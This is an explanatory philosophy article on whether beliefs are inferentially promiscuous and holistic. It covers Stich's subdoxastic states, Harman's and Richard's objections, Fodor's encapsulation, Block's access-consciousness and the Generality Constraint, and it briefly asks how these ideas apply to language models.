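# Are Beliefs Inferentially Promiscuous and Holistic in Individuation?

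## What are the two claims about belief?

A belief is the state of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as people's beliefs that they have heads, that a mug is on the desk, or that salmon are fish. People still hold these beliefs while asleep or busy with something else. Philosophers call all of these beliefs, without implying the faith or doubt that "I believe" often suggests in conversation.

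Philosophers have made two claims about how beliefs relate to one another. The first, inferential promiscuity, is that almost any belief can help produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. The second, holism, is that which belief a person holds depends on what else that person believes. These claims answer different questions, and a philosopher can accept either without the other. They are easy to confuse because both suggest a picture of the mind as a web.

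### Content and inference

The content of a belief is what the person believes. English usually gives the content in a that-clause, as in "Ani believes that salmon are fish". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish. Ani, who does not know that whales are mammals, believes that whales are fish too, but Sanjay denies that they are.

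Ani could believe, hope or doubt that salmon are fish, so content alone does not make a state a belief. Many philosophers, known as functionalists, think the difference lies in a state's typical causes and effects. A belief typically arises when a person looks at something in good conditions, or reflects on other things from which the content follows. It typically leads the person to assert the content when there is reason to speak sincerely, and to act on it when some desire makes it relevant. If Ani wants fish for dinner, she may well buy salmon. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, add that a believer treats the content as settled when deliberating, so Ani plans the meal without reconsidering whether salmon are fish. Some philosophers also require a representation in the head, perhaps something like a sentence. Others think a belief is just a pattern in how a person acts, speaks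 and feels, whatever produces that pattern. Both claims make sense on either view.

Inference is the process by which some beliefs produce another. Ani believes that salmon are fish and that tonight's guest eats no fish. Putting the two together, she comes to believe that the guest will not eat salmon. She could not have reached this conclusion from either belief alone. Inference in this sense happens in a mind and matches logic only loosely, since people do not draw most of the consequences of their beliefs and draw some conclusions that do not follow.

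Inference also relies on much that is left unstated. The philosopher Eric Marcus gives the case of a parent who finds money missing from a wallet and infers that a son is stealing again. The parent needs background beliefs to infer this, such as that no one else had the opportunity and that money does not just disappear. The parent must also hold these beliefs in mind together. Someone who represses the suspicion because it is too painful will not draw the conclusion.

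### What a belief can do, and what makes it that belief

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous". For example, someone who believes that p and then comes to believe that if p then q may well infer that q, and q can be almost anything. Suppose Ani, who believes that salmon are fish, bets her brother ten euros that they are. She now believes that if salmon are fish, he owes her ten euros, so a belief about zoology helps produce a belief about money. With a different conditional belief, she could have reached a conclusion about the weather or the train times. She can also infer that salmon are fish from beliefs about other things. If she trusts a certain encyclopedia, she can infer it from a belief about the words on one of its pages.

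Stich held that a person's beliefs form a network with a vast number of possible inferential routes from each belief to almost any other. He called this inferential integration, and he used it to separate beliefs from other states that carry information, such as the ones behind depth perception. The claim is about which inferences are possible, so it does not imply that people draw every inference open to them. Stich also did not hold that a human mind can make every inference that logic permits, and he allowed that there may be some beliefs that nobody can reach by inference.

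Holism is a claim about individuation. To individuate beliefs is to say what makes a belief the belief it is, and so when two beliefs are the same. For example, Ani and Sanjay would both say "salmon are fish", but Ani places salmon in a class that includes whales and Sanjay does not. That difference may affect what each of them believes about salmon, so they may not have the same belief even though they use the same words.

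Block (1998), in *Holism*, divides the possible answers three ways. Atomism is the view that the content of a belief depends on none of its links to other beliefs. Molecularism is the view that the content depends on links to a limited set of other beliefs, a set small enough for people with very different opinions to share. Holism is the view that the content of each belief depends on the believer's whole body of beliefs, or a very large part of it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief uses "atomism" more loosely and lets the atomist admit a few special links, such as definitions. On Block's division a view of that kind is molecularist.)

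An atomist will say that Ani and Sanjay share their belief about salmon. A molecularist will probably agree, holding that the content of "fish" depends on a link to, say, "animal", which both accept, and not on any link to whales. A holist will say that the two beliefs differ, or at least would differ if the disagreement spread far enough.

Holists differ on how much the surrounding beliefs must diverge before two beliefs differ in content. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who opposed holism, defined it very strictly in *Psychosemantics* (1987), as the view that the content of a belief depends on everything the believer takes to be relevant to whether it is true. On that definition, Ani and Sanjay believe different things about salmon as soon as one of them counts some fact as relevant that the other does not. In *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a review of Fodor's book, Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991)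 object that they cannot think of anyone who has explicitly endorsed such a radical doctrine. Stich's own version, which follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, is milder. It holds that two beliefs differ in content if the beliefs surrounding them differ substantially, and one disagreement about whales is presumably not substantial. This version is harder to refute but vaguer, because it includes no measure of how similar the surrounding beliefs must be.

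### The four combinations

Promiscuity concerns what beliefs can combine with in inference, and holism concerns what they depend on. If beliefs are promiscuous, they are like a toy brick that clips onto almost any other brick, though the brick keeps its own shape whatever it clips onto. If they are holistic, they are like a child's place as the tallest in the class, which depends on the height of every other child but does not fit the child to combine with anything. As stated, the two claims need not be true or false together, so beliefs could be only promiscuous, only holistic, both, or neither.

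| Can the state feed inference to almost any conclusion? | Does its content depend on most of the others? | Holder or illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stich, with the milder holism |
| Yes | No | Jerry Fodor |
| No | Yes | No well-known holder; an imagined animal that has a single map and uses it only to find its way |
| No | No | Bacteria that steer by internal magnets (an illustration only, since few would credit them with beliefs) |

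Fodor's position shows that a serious theory of mind can combine wide inferential use with atomism. He thought that the systems for perception and language are "encapsulated", meaning that they lack access to most of what a person believes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he contrasted them with the central systems that form beliefs and make decisions, and he strongly resisted later attempts to divide those into modules too. Mandelbaum and Ballarini likewise place Fodor among the philosophers who think that all of a person's beliefs sit in one interconnected web. This is a view about access and not quite the same as Stich's claim, but it has much the same implication, because any belief in the central system may bear on any question that comes up there.

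Fodor, however, was an atomist about content. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, gives two reasons for his hostility to holism. Fodor thought it threatened the idea that psychology explains behaviour by laws, and that it opened the way to relativism, which he found deeply offensive. Block reports that Fodor even insisted that there could be "punctate minds", each with only one belief. Such a mind could believe that salmon are fish and nothing else. The belief would produce no conclusions, because it would have no other beliefs to combine with, but on Fodor's view it would still have its content. If the mind gained a second belief, that the guest eats no fish, it could infer that the guest eats no salmon, without any change in what the first belief is about.

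Suppose an animal has one map of its territory, which it uses only to choose routes, and a mark on the map stands for the water hole only because of where it lies among all the other marks. The content of each mark then depends on the whole map, but the animal draws only a narrow range of conclusions from the marks. Anyone who thinks a belief must be available for wide inference will deny that these marks are beliefs, which may be why holism without promiscuity has no obvious defenders.

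Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides them down into deeper water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske treated such a magnet as representing the direction of safe water, because indicating that direction is its function. On this view, the magnet's content doesn't depend on any surrounding beliefs, and its only use is in steering. Dretske did not count the bacteria as believers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought belief required an integrated set of such representational systems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour.

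### Holism about evidence and holism about storage

Philosophers also use "holism" for a view about evidence, called confirmation holism. W. V. Quine argued that statements about the world face "the tribunal of sense experience not individually but only as a corporate body". Suppose Sanjay shows Ani a film of a whale suckling its calf. The film counts against her belief that whales are fish only if she also believes that fish do not suckle their young, that the film is genuine and that the animal in it is a whale. She could give up any one of these beliefs instead. Confirmation holism concerns what gives a person reason to keep or drop a belief. It does not imply that Ani's opinion of the film is part of what makes her belief about whales the belief it is.

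Confirmation holism leads to holism about content only with a further premise. Block supplies the usual one, the logical positivists' doctrine that the meaning of a sentence is the method of verifying it. If meaning is a matter of confirmation, and confirmation involves whole theories, then meaning involves whole theories too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) lists this argument among several direct arguments for holism, each of which starts from some account of what meaning is. A philosopher who rejects the positivists' premise can agree with Quine about evidence and still be an atomist about content.

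The word is also used for a claim about storage, that one physical state holds many beliefs at once. The standard example is a map. Someone who moves a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction from the mountain to the oasis. But someone who changes "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "the peak is 20 km north of the river" in a list of sentences leaves every other sentence as it was, and has to work out the consequences one by one. Maps also save space. A person who believes that there are eight planets presumably believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and a single map of the solar system covers all of these.

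Shared storage doesn't settle whether holism is true of beliefs' content. Each mark on a map might represent its place because of a separate causal connection to that place, and beliefs stored together could likewise have their contents independently, as atomism claims. Separate storage doesn't settle the question either, though it gives some reason to doubt holism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if beliefs are like sentences on a chalkboard, it is natural to suppose that each could exist without the rest, and holism appears incompatible with some theories of this kind. But chess pieces stand on separate squares, and whether a bishop pins a knight still depends on where other pieces stand. The contents of separately stored beliefs could depend on one another in a similar way.

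### Ascribing beliefs to people, animals and language models

The answers affect who has beliefs and which beliefs they have. If Fodor's strict definition of holism were true of people, Ani and Sanjay would probably share no beliefs, and it would be hard to say what they disagree about when they argue over whales. Hardly anyone would fall under a generalization such as "thirsty people who believe there is water in front of them will try to drink." The difficulty is greater with animals. Davidson argued that a dog barking up a tree does not believe that a squirrel is in the tree, because the dog lacks the surrounding beliefs about trees, such as that they have roots and need water. His critics reply that dogs have their own rich grasp of trees through scent and marking territory, and that people who know no chemistry can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about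 it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise both issues. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that much of the older literature allowed artificial systems such as chess computers to have beliefs only in a derivative sense, or only on theories that look to dispositions alone, and that language models make this assumption harder to defend. If promiscuity is a mark of belief, it matters whether a model that can state a fact can also use it in reasoning about unrelated subjects. If holism is true, it matters how much of what the model has learned resembles what people believe, since "believes that salmon are fish" might otherwise mean different things for Sanjay and the model.

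## Why did Stich separate beliefs from other states that carry information?

Stich introduced inferential promiscuity while asking where a person's beliefs come from. People infer many of their beliefs from others, but they cannot infer all of them, because their reasons would then run in a circle or go back for ever. Descartes and his followers thought that only beliefs about one's own mind, such as what one seems to see, come without inference. Other philosophers add ordinary perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that a pig is nearby when one sees it. On either account, something in the mind must produce the beliefs that people do not infer. Stich gave the name "subdoxastic", from the Greek word for belief, to states that carry information and help produce these beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

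Stich wanted to find out what criteria people use when they refuse to call other information-carrying states beliefs. He also wanted to persuade psychologists, who in 1978 mostly ignored the distinction, that it marks a real difference in the mind.

### Grammar, depth and pupils

English speakers can tell that "What did Ani buy salmon and?" is not a proper sentence, though few could say what rule it breaks. After a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, people with no training can sort new ones with impressive consistency, but they cannot say how they do it. They hear a sentence and simply come to believe that it is grammatical. Stich thought it plausible that the mechanism producing this belief uses stored information about the grammar of the language. For simplicity, he assumed that speakers store the rules themselves, although he suspected that this was false. The example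 is therefore a thought experiment about how people would classify states that store grammatical rules if they existed.

Stich's example from vision came from the psychologist Bela Julesz, who showed people pairs of random patterns of black and white dots, one for each eye. When the two patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it, depending on whether he shifted it toward the nose or toward the ears. Because the dots were random, neither pattern contained any clue to depth on its own. The visual system must have measured binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images. The viewers believed that some dots looked nearer than others, but they could not say why.

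The psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of a young woman that were almost identical, except that he had enlarged the pupils in one. The men regularly said that she looked more attractive in that one. They could not explain why, and most could not find any difference between the photographs. Something in the men had presumably registered the size of the pupils and influenced what they believed about her looks.

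### Access to consciousness

Stich took access to consciousness to be one mark of belief, and he grouped several abilities under that name. Normal adults can generally report what they believe. If someone asks Ani whether salmon are fish, she will say that they are, unless she wants to deceive or keep quiet. She can also say that she believes it, which is a separate ability, since toddlers can agree that something is so before they can answer "Do you believe that?" Even if Ani were temporarily paralysed and could not speak, the question about salmon would usually bring the thought to mind.

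To allow for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, which look like an exception, Stich required only that a person would have access to a belief if nothing interfered. A repressed belief can meet this condition because some mechanism is blocking access that the person would otherwise have. He thought people would be much more reluctant to accept a class of beliefs that, by their nature, nobody could report or become aware of.

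Stored rules of grammar would be among the states that carry information but are not beliefs. Speakers are not aware of these rules, and if they were, linguists would find grammars far easier to write. People who viewed Julesz's stereograms likewise had no access to the information about disparity between the two images, only to its result, that some dots looked nearer.

Hess's photographs are a harder case. Some of the men might have noticed the larger pupils if Hess had asked them to compare the eyes. Their state was like an ordinary belief in that respect, since most beliefs are out of mind until something calls them up. A woman thinking about other things still believes that her mother's maiden name was Novak, for example, and will recall it if asked. If access were the only mark of belief, it would be hard to deny that the men believed the pupils were larger. Stich admitted that the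 inclination to deny it is weaker here than in his other examples. He suggested that a question about the pupils would lead the men to form a new belief, whereas the question about the name brings up an old one. But the men would give the same answer either way, so he needed some further difference between a belief that is not currently in mind and a state that merely helps to produce a belief.

### Inferential integration

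Stich attributed that difference to how beliefs combine. Given suitable further beliefs, he wrote, "almost any belief can play a role in the inference to any other". The state that Hess's men were in could contribute to far fewer inferences. Suppose the woman's earlobes are also larger in the retouched photograph, and one of the men notices this. If he believes that her pupils are larger too, he may well conclude that several features of her face are enlarged. If he has only the state that registered her pupils, he probably will not draw that conclusion unless the state first leads him to notice their size. The information about her pupils affects his opinion of her looks, but it does not combine with his belief about her earlobes.

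Stich did not think that people draw every inference open to them, or that they can acquire every belief by inference. But even a belief they cannot acquire this way could serve as a premise. He claimed that subdoxastic states have only a narrow range of inferential connections to and from beliefs, not that they play no part in inference.

The difference is therefore one of degree, and some states may fall in between. Implicit attitudes may be an example. These are associations that show in what people do, though people may sincerely deny having them. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words also meet standards like Stich's only imperfectly.

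Stich's best-known illustration comes from grammar. Suppose that r is a rule about which earlier noun "himself" can refer to, and that the part of Ani's mind that handles language stores r. From reading about a dispute in linguistics, she believes that if r, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If the stored rule worked as a belief does, she would combine it with that conditional and conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but she does not. A linguist who believes both r and the conditional would probably draw that conclusion, even if r were false and no speaker's mind stored it.

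Ani and the linguist each have a state that represents r, and they believe the same conditional, so the difference between them must lie in what the two states can do. Ani also has the relevant concepts, since she needs them to believe the conditional, though Gareth Evans and Martin Davies later made it a test of belief whether the stored state itself draws on the thinker's concepts. Stich reported no experiment on such cases, but this case hardly needs one. If stored rules could serve as premises in this way, ordinary speakers could check a linguist's theory by reasoning from the rules in their own heads. Linguists cannot do this even for their native languages. A linguist may believe that no rule of a certain type has some feature, while storing a rule of that type that does, without seeing any conflict. Once the linguist comes to believe the rule, he or she has reason to doubt the generalization.

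Some of what speakers know about their language may not be isolated in this way. Natalia Waights Hickman argues that speakers have rationally accessible knowledge of what words and sentences mean, and use it when they communicate. If so, knowledge of meaning is much closer to belief than stored grammar is.

### Isolation in both directions

Subdoxastic states are also hard to reach from beliefs, and they lead directly to few beliefs. In Julesz's experiment, some state in a viewer's visual system might represent that a certain dot falls slightly nearer the nose on the left retina than the matching dot does on the right (d). This state can lead directly only to beliefs about which dots look nearer, and perhaps about a few other features of the scene. But the belief that d could lead to beliefs about almost anything. For example, a viewer who believes that d, and that d would mean the projector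 is misaligned, can conclude that someone should fix the projector.

The viewer could also come to believe that d in many ways. A trustworthy experimenter might tell her, or she might read it off an instrument. She could infer it from a belief about the weather if she also believed a conditional linking the weather to d. None of this would put her visual system into the state that registers d. Stich thought it most likely that no belief could produce that state by inference. So if the experimenter lied to her about the disparity, she might form a false belief about her retinas, but the dots would presumably look the same.

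If the state that registers d were a belief, it would have to be the belief that d, since no other belief is a better candidate. But people are reluctant to say the viewer believes d, because the state differs so much from that belief in what can produce it and what it can produce. Stich could still say that the state represents d. On his account, a state represents d if it resembles the belief that d in some interesting way, such as in its usual causes or in part of its inferential pattern. How close the resemblance must be depends on the purposes of the research. He was therefore using inferential connections to decide which belief a state could be, as well as whether it is a belief at all. This is a step toward the claim about individuation, but it falls well short of holism because it doesn't imply that most of a belief's connections matter to its content.

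### Harman's objection

An argument by the philosopher Gilbert Harman threatened to remove the distinction altogether. It has two stages, one about perception and one about inference.

Harman (1973) held in *Thought* that perception is a kind of inference. People judge how far away things are from cues such as which surfaces overlap others and how texture changes with distance, and the cues make those judgments reasonable. He answered the objection that this stretches the word "inference" by saying that people naturally describe computers as drawing conclusions, and that psychologists treat a perceiver as a kind of computer. Descartes could have accepted this much by taking the premises to be beliefs about how things look. But Harman thought that how things look is already partly a result of inference from overlap and texture. He found no more basic level of visual experience to supply the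 premises, so he traced the inference back to the stimulation of the retina.

He also held that inference relates only beliefs. If a perceiver uses the stimulation of the retina as a premise, there is some reason to say that the perceiver believes it. The same would apply to every state between the retina and the final judgment, including the measurement of disparity in Julesz's experiment, so there would be no states left to call subdoxastic.

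Stich largely accepted that perception involves inference. He argued that this depends on whether the process that leads from the retina to a belief is like the process that leads from old beliefs to new ones, not on whether the word "inference" sounds natural. He thought only research could settle the question, and psychologists did not yet understand either process well enough. Still, early computer models made him think that the two might be essentially alike.

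Stich rejected the principle that inference relates only beliefs. If researchers find inference deep in the visual system, he said, they will have learned that inference extends to states other than beliefs, not that ordinary people have beliefs about their retinas. But this reply complicates the traditional picture he began with, because the belief that some dots look nearer might be inferred from a measurement of disparity. Epistemologists could then call that belief non-inferential only in the narrower sense that the viewer does not infer it from any other belief.

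The dispute is partly about words, since Harman widened the use of "belief" to save a principle and Stich gave up the principle to keep the ordinary use. But Stich argued that the boundary between beliefs and other states that carry information would exist whatever we called them. If the states that people ordinarily call beliefs do work differently from the rest, anyone who adopts Harman's usage will need a new word for them.

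Harman had trouble saying what the perceiver believes. He rejected the obvious answer, that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because the typical perceiver knows nothing about her retinal nerve, and he suggested that the content might be impossible to put into words. Stich replied that any sentence would run into the same difficulty. The perceiver would be unable to report its content and could hardly reason from it, which is why nobody wants to attribute the belief to her. In Stich's view, the content is easy enough to state, but it is a mistake to say that she believes it.

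This is a good reply to Harman, but it does not rule out other broad uses of the word "belief". In *Judgement and Justification* (1988), the philosopher William Lycan allowed that the subsystems of a mind may have beliefs. Part of the visual system might have beliefs about how texture varies across a scene, even if the person has no such beliefs. Lycan could accept everything Stich said about isolation and treat it as a difference between a person's beliefs and a subsystem's beliefs.

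Reviewing the book in 1993, Stich conceded that Lycan had argued plausibly that this usage had advantages, but he doubted that it could explain what a subsystem's beliefs are about. Lycan held, in part, that a state has the content of a given sentence if it plays roughly the same inferential role in its own system as the sentence plays for people. Stich said that he had few beliefs about texture gradients, but they were connected with beliefs on all sorts of topics. If his own gradients were radically different, his depth perception would suffer, he could not drive safely, and he would get to the theatre in New York less often. A visual subsystem has no beliefs about driving or the theatre, so it is unclear which sentence its states could match. Stich asked for more detail on how similar the roles must be. The same question could also be asked about Stich's 1978 account of representation,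 which relied on resemblance too and set no minimum.

### Isolation and encapsulation

Five years after Stich's paper, Fodor made a related distinction in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that perception and language depend on modules, systems that have most of nine features. The most important is informational encapsulation, the lack of access to information stored elsewhere in the mind. The usual example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them and believes they are equal, because the visual system cannot use that belief.

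Encapsulation limits what a process can draw on, whereas isolation in Stich's sense mainly limits what a state can contribute to. An encapsulated system can still produce results that are available for every kind of reasoning. For example, someone who sees the Müller-Lyer lines can report that they look unequal, infer that the drawing is a trick, and bet a friend that a ruler will show them to be equal. Conversely, a process could draw on everything a person believes but have intermediate steps that the person can neither report nor reason from.

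Another feature on Fodor's list, limited central accessibility, is closer to what Stich had in mind. It restricts the flow of information out of a system. For example, a listener is aware of what a speaker said, but not of the analyses of sound and syntax that the listener's mind used to work it out. Fodor's and Stich's views also overlap in cases where beliefs fail to influence perception. If no belief can produce the state that registers d, one likely reason is that the visual system is encapsulated.

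Evidence against encapsulation therefore matters to Stich, though less than it does to Fodor. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence in which the first sound of a word was missing. They filled the gap to make "wheel" when the "-eel" was on the axle, and "peel" when it was on the orange. This suggests that understanding the context can affect how people perceive speech. If so, beliefs may sometimes influence states inside a perceptual system. But Stich's general claim was only that such influences are few and specialized, and helping to fill in a missing consonant is a specialized influence. The Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures, and adults in some hunter-gatherer groups of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may be due to what people see while growing up, which is compatible with a visual system that is unaffected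 by their current beliefs.

### Why do access and integration go together?

Being able to report a state seems different from being able to reason widely from it, yet beliefs typically allow both and Stich's subdoxastic states allow neither. Stich ended his paper by asking whether this is an accident or the result of some underlying mechanism. He suspected it was more than an accident, but jokingly admitted that he could not identify any premises from which he had inferred this.

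Block (1995) combined access and integration in one definition. He distinguished experience, or what it is like to be in a state, from access-consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is inferentially promiscuous, a phrase he took from Stich, and ready for use in the rational control of action and speech. By promiscuous he meant ready to serve as a premise in reasoning, which is a weaker condition than Stich's. He gave speech the least weight so that chimpanzees could have access-conscious states. A definition does not explain why the same states should be ready for all these uses, but a model of the mind that Block also discussed might. In that model, information becomes access-conscious when it reaches an executive system that controls action and speech. If the same system also does the reasoning, access and integration have a common cause.

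Block's discussion of blindsight fits this idea. People with blindsight have brain damage that leaves them apparently unable to see in part of the visual field, but they can correctly guess what is there. Block describes a patient who guesses that a letter in the blind area is an X. The patient cannot use this information as a premise until he hears his own guess and believes it. The information then enters his reasoning through a new belief, much as Stich thought Hess's men would form a new belief if asked about the pupils.

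Atkinson and Davies (1995), in *Consciousness without conflation*, suggested that experience explains access, meaning a state's readiness for use in reasoning and report. This readiness is a disposition, like fragility, so it is natural to ask what underlying property explains it. They thought that, according to common sense, people can report a pain and act on it because they feel it. A belief might similarly be available for reasoning and report because it is conscious. This explanation works better for a thought that someone is having now than for most beliefs. Even in dreamless sleep, Ani believes that salmon are fish, but she has no experience then that could explain why the belief is available.

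Declan Smithies avoids this difficulty in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019) by holding that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously when one considers the question. He tests the view with two variations on the Chomsky example. In the first, a woman is disposed to judge that r and believes that if r then Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds her irrational and concludes that she must believe r, since a merely subdoxastic state would not commit her to any inference. In the second, she is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken but not to judge that r. Smithies finds this irrational too, but concludes that she does not believe r, because the state that represents r gives her no rational basis for the inference. If he is right, a state is a belief because the person has access to it, and rationality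 requires people with such access to use the state widely in inference. Access and wide inference would then go together in anyone who is reasonably rational.

Someone who favours integration can dispute the case in which she infers without judging. Perhaps she does believe r but cannot tell that she does. The case in which she judges without inferring is also hard to imagine fully. If she consciously judges that r while thinking of the conditional, she can presumably use that judgment as a premise, and it is not clear what would stop her from drawing the conclusion. Access may therefore bring at least some integration, though perhaps much less than she would need to use r in reaching almost any conclusion.

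## How widely must a state feed inference to count as a belief?

Inferential promiscuity separates Stich's clear cases well enough. It is harder to apply to an animal that reasons well about its rivals but not about its food, or to a person who cannot combine two of her beliefs in an inference. How we classify these cases depends on exactly what the claim requires.

### What the claim requires

Stich worded the claim in two ways. In one, almost any belief can contribute to an inference to any other, so a few beliefs may be useless as premises. In the other, possible inferences lead "from every belief to almost any other", so every belief can serve as a premise, but a few may be impossible to infer. The second wording fits his paper better, since he mentioned exceptions only among conclusions. On that wording, the inferences a state can contribute to are better evidence that it is a belief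 than the inferences that can lead to it.

Because the claim is about possible inferences, Ani's failure to draw a conclusion is evidence that one of her states is not a belief only if she has a suitable further belief, considers the two together, and still cannot draw the conclusion. A single apparent failure is therefore weak evidence, because she may have lacked the further belief, failed to think of it, or drawn the conclusion but acted on impulse.

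The further beliefs do not have to be true or sensible, and she does not have to hold them already. This makes the claim easy, perhaps too easy, to satisfy.

### The threat of triviality

In the example of the bet, Ani used a conditional to get from her belief about salmon to a conclusion about money, and with other conditionals she could reach any other conclusion she can think of. This range comes from the conditionals, not from anything about salmon, because a conditional can link any two thoughts. A state that can combine with one conditional can presumably combine with the rest, and so can lead to almost any conclusion. The question of how widely a state must feed inference then becomes whether it can combine with conditionals at all.

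The test still excludes some states, since a speaker's stored rules of grammar do not combine with the speaker's conditional beliefs. But the philosopher Mark Richard argued in 1994 that subdoxastic states also pass the test on some ways of understanding inference. Skidelsky (2007) sets out Richard's arguments in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*. Suppose an inference is just a causal process leading from some states to another. The state in Ani's visual system that registers disparity causes her to believe that some dots look nearer, and that belief, with others, can lead her to almost any conclusion. If the two processes count as one longer process, the visual state can lead almost anywhere too. Stich could deny that they count as one, but Richard wanted a non-arbitrary reason for denying it.

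Stich's examples suggest one. He compared what the state and the corresponding belief can each lead to directly. In the joined process, Ani's belief about how the dots look combines with her other beliefs. The state that registers disparity contributes only by producing that belief, and is never itself a premise alongside a conditional.

Richard's other case is harder to dismiss. Whenever Ani's language system registers a sentence with a certain grammatical structure, she comes to believe that Finland has invaded Canada. Something in her head might then act as a conditional linking that structure to the invasion, and the same general process that applies modus ponens (inferring q from p and "if p then q") to her beliefs might take her from the registered structure to the belief about the invasion. If so, a subdoxastic state can be a premise in modus ponens. But the case is imaginary, and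 one odd connection falls well short of Ani's ability to combine a belief with a conditional she learned a minute ago.

Richard also pointed out that ordinary beliefs sometimes fail to combine. Someone may believe that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and that Clemens is asleep, without inferring that there will be trouble. Twain and Clemens are the same man, so "Clemens is asleep" is true whenever "Twain is asleep" is. But the two represent the same situation in different forms, and the person may not know that both names refer to one man. Richard suggested that the mind probably also represents grammatical rules in a different form from ordinary beliefs. If so, Ani's failure to draw a conclusion about Chomsky from her stored rule would not show that the rule is the wrong kind of state to be a belief, just as the failure to infer trouble does not show this about the belief that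 Clemens is asleep.

### What lets a state combine with a conditional?

A state has to match the p in "if p then q" to combine with that conditional. Philosophers have explained this match by the concepts a thinker uses and by the form in which the mind stores beliefs.

The first explanation starts from the Generality Constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. According to this constraint, a person who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for any property G that the person has an idea of. If Ani can think that salmon are fish and that whales are large, she can also think that salmon are large and that whales are fish. Evans held that thinking that a is F uses two abilities together, one for thinking about a and one for thinking of things as F, and that each is also used in many other thoughts. When Ani believes that if salmon are fish then her brother owes her ten euros,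 she uses the same two abilities as when she believes that salmon are fish, so she already has most of what she needs to connect the two beliefs. She also needs to understand "if", which the constraint does not cover.

Martin Davies used this idea in 1989 to explain the difference Stich had found. He accepted that beliefs are integrated and subdoxastic states are not, but he thought this followed from a more basic difference in whether the subject needs the relevant concepts. Nobody can believe that water is odourless without the concepts of water and of being odourless, but Ani's visual system can register binocular disparity even if she has never heard of it. Davies allowed that the states of a single subsystem might happen to recombine with one another as Evans required. But beliefs and subdoxastic states do not recombine with each other. Suppose Ani thinks that her brother is generous,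 while her visual system registers that a certain dot has a disparity of five seconds of arc. She may be unable to think anything about disparity, and her visual system contains no information about her brother's character.

Philosophers disagree about how much recombination to demand. Some would exempt combinations that mix categories, such as "Caesar is a prime number", because they think such sentences are nonsense and express no thought. Camp (2004), in *The generality constraint, nonsense, and categorial restrictions*, rejects these exemptions and holds that a grammatically well-formed sentence can be absurd but meaningful. This fits Stich's claim, since absurd premises also have consequences. Someone who believed that Caesar was a prime number could infer that a prime number had crossed the Rubicon. *The generality of particular thought* (2010), by contrast, objects to two arguments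 for Evans's strong constraint and defends a weaker one. On the weaker version, a person who can think that a is F need only be able to combine a with a reasonable range of other properties, and F with a reasonable range of other things. A belief could then have gaps in what it can combine with, and the yes-or-no question would again become a matter of degree.

The explanation from form is Fodor's language-of-thought hypothesis, on which the mind represents things with internal symbols arranged somewhat like the words in a sentence. If the belief that p and the first half of "if p then q" contain the same symbols in the same arrangement, a simple process can detect the match and produce q, whatever p and q are about. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) defend the hypothesis and list inferential promiscuity among six properties that they think tend to occur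 together. The others include separable parts, a structure that applies predicates to subjects, and logical symbols such as NOT, OR and IF. Their notion of promiscuity differs a little from Stich's because they require that the mind be able to use a representation in inference automatically and without help from a natural language such as English.

On their account, the rules of inference can be built into the way the mind works, so people can follow them without representing them. This agrees with Davies's observation, taken from Fodor, that people reason by modus ponens and offer the premises as their reasons, though many could not state the rule.

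The hypothesis explains how a single process can reason about fish, money and trains, but it does not define belief. A process that leads from "A or B" and "not A" to B depends only on the logical symbols. As Quilty-Dunn and colleagues acknowledge, A and B could be maps, so a state might combine with conditionals without being sentence-like inside. A sentence-like form also does not guarantee wide use. In separate work, Quilty-Dunn argues that perception represents objects in sentence-like structures, and that these structures develop before creatures can use them in inference. If he is right, a state also needs to be available to some process that reasons across subjects.

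### Is there a principled line?

Skidelsky argues that none of access, integration, or the use of concepts draws a principled line between beliefs and subdoxastic states. In the strong sense, a principled criterion would give a sufficient condition for placing a state on one side of the line. In a weaker sense, it would at least avoid classing as subdoxastic any state plainly quite different from stored grammar or early visual processing. The access criterion fails if people can have unconscious beliefs, and Skidelsky thinks the integration criterion fails if Richard's cases are sound.

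Skidelsky objects that Davies's account misclassifies perceptual experience. People can see a particular shade of green without having a concept of that shade, and many philosophers, including Davies, conclude that experience can represent things the perceiver has no concepts for. If a lack of concepts made a state subdoxastic, seeing the shade would be subdoxastic, like the measurement of disparity, even though it is a conscious experience. Davies could reply that he meant only to separate beliefs from information processing, not to classify every mental state. Skidelsky answers that the weaker requirement then becomes trivial, and that a lack of concepts still isn't enough to make a state subdoxastic.

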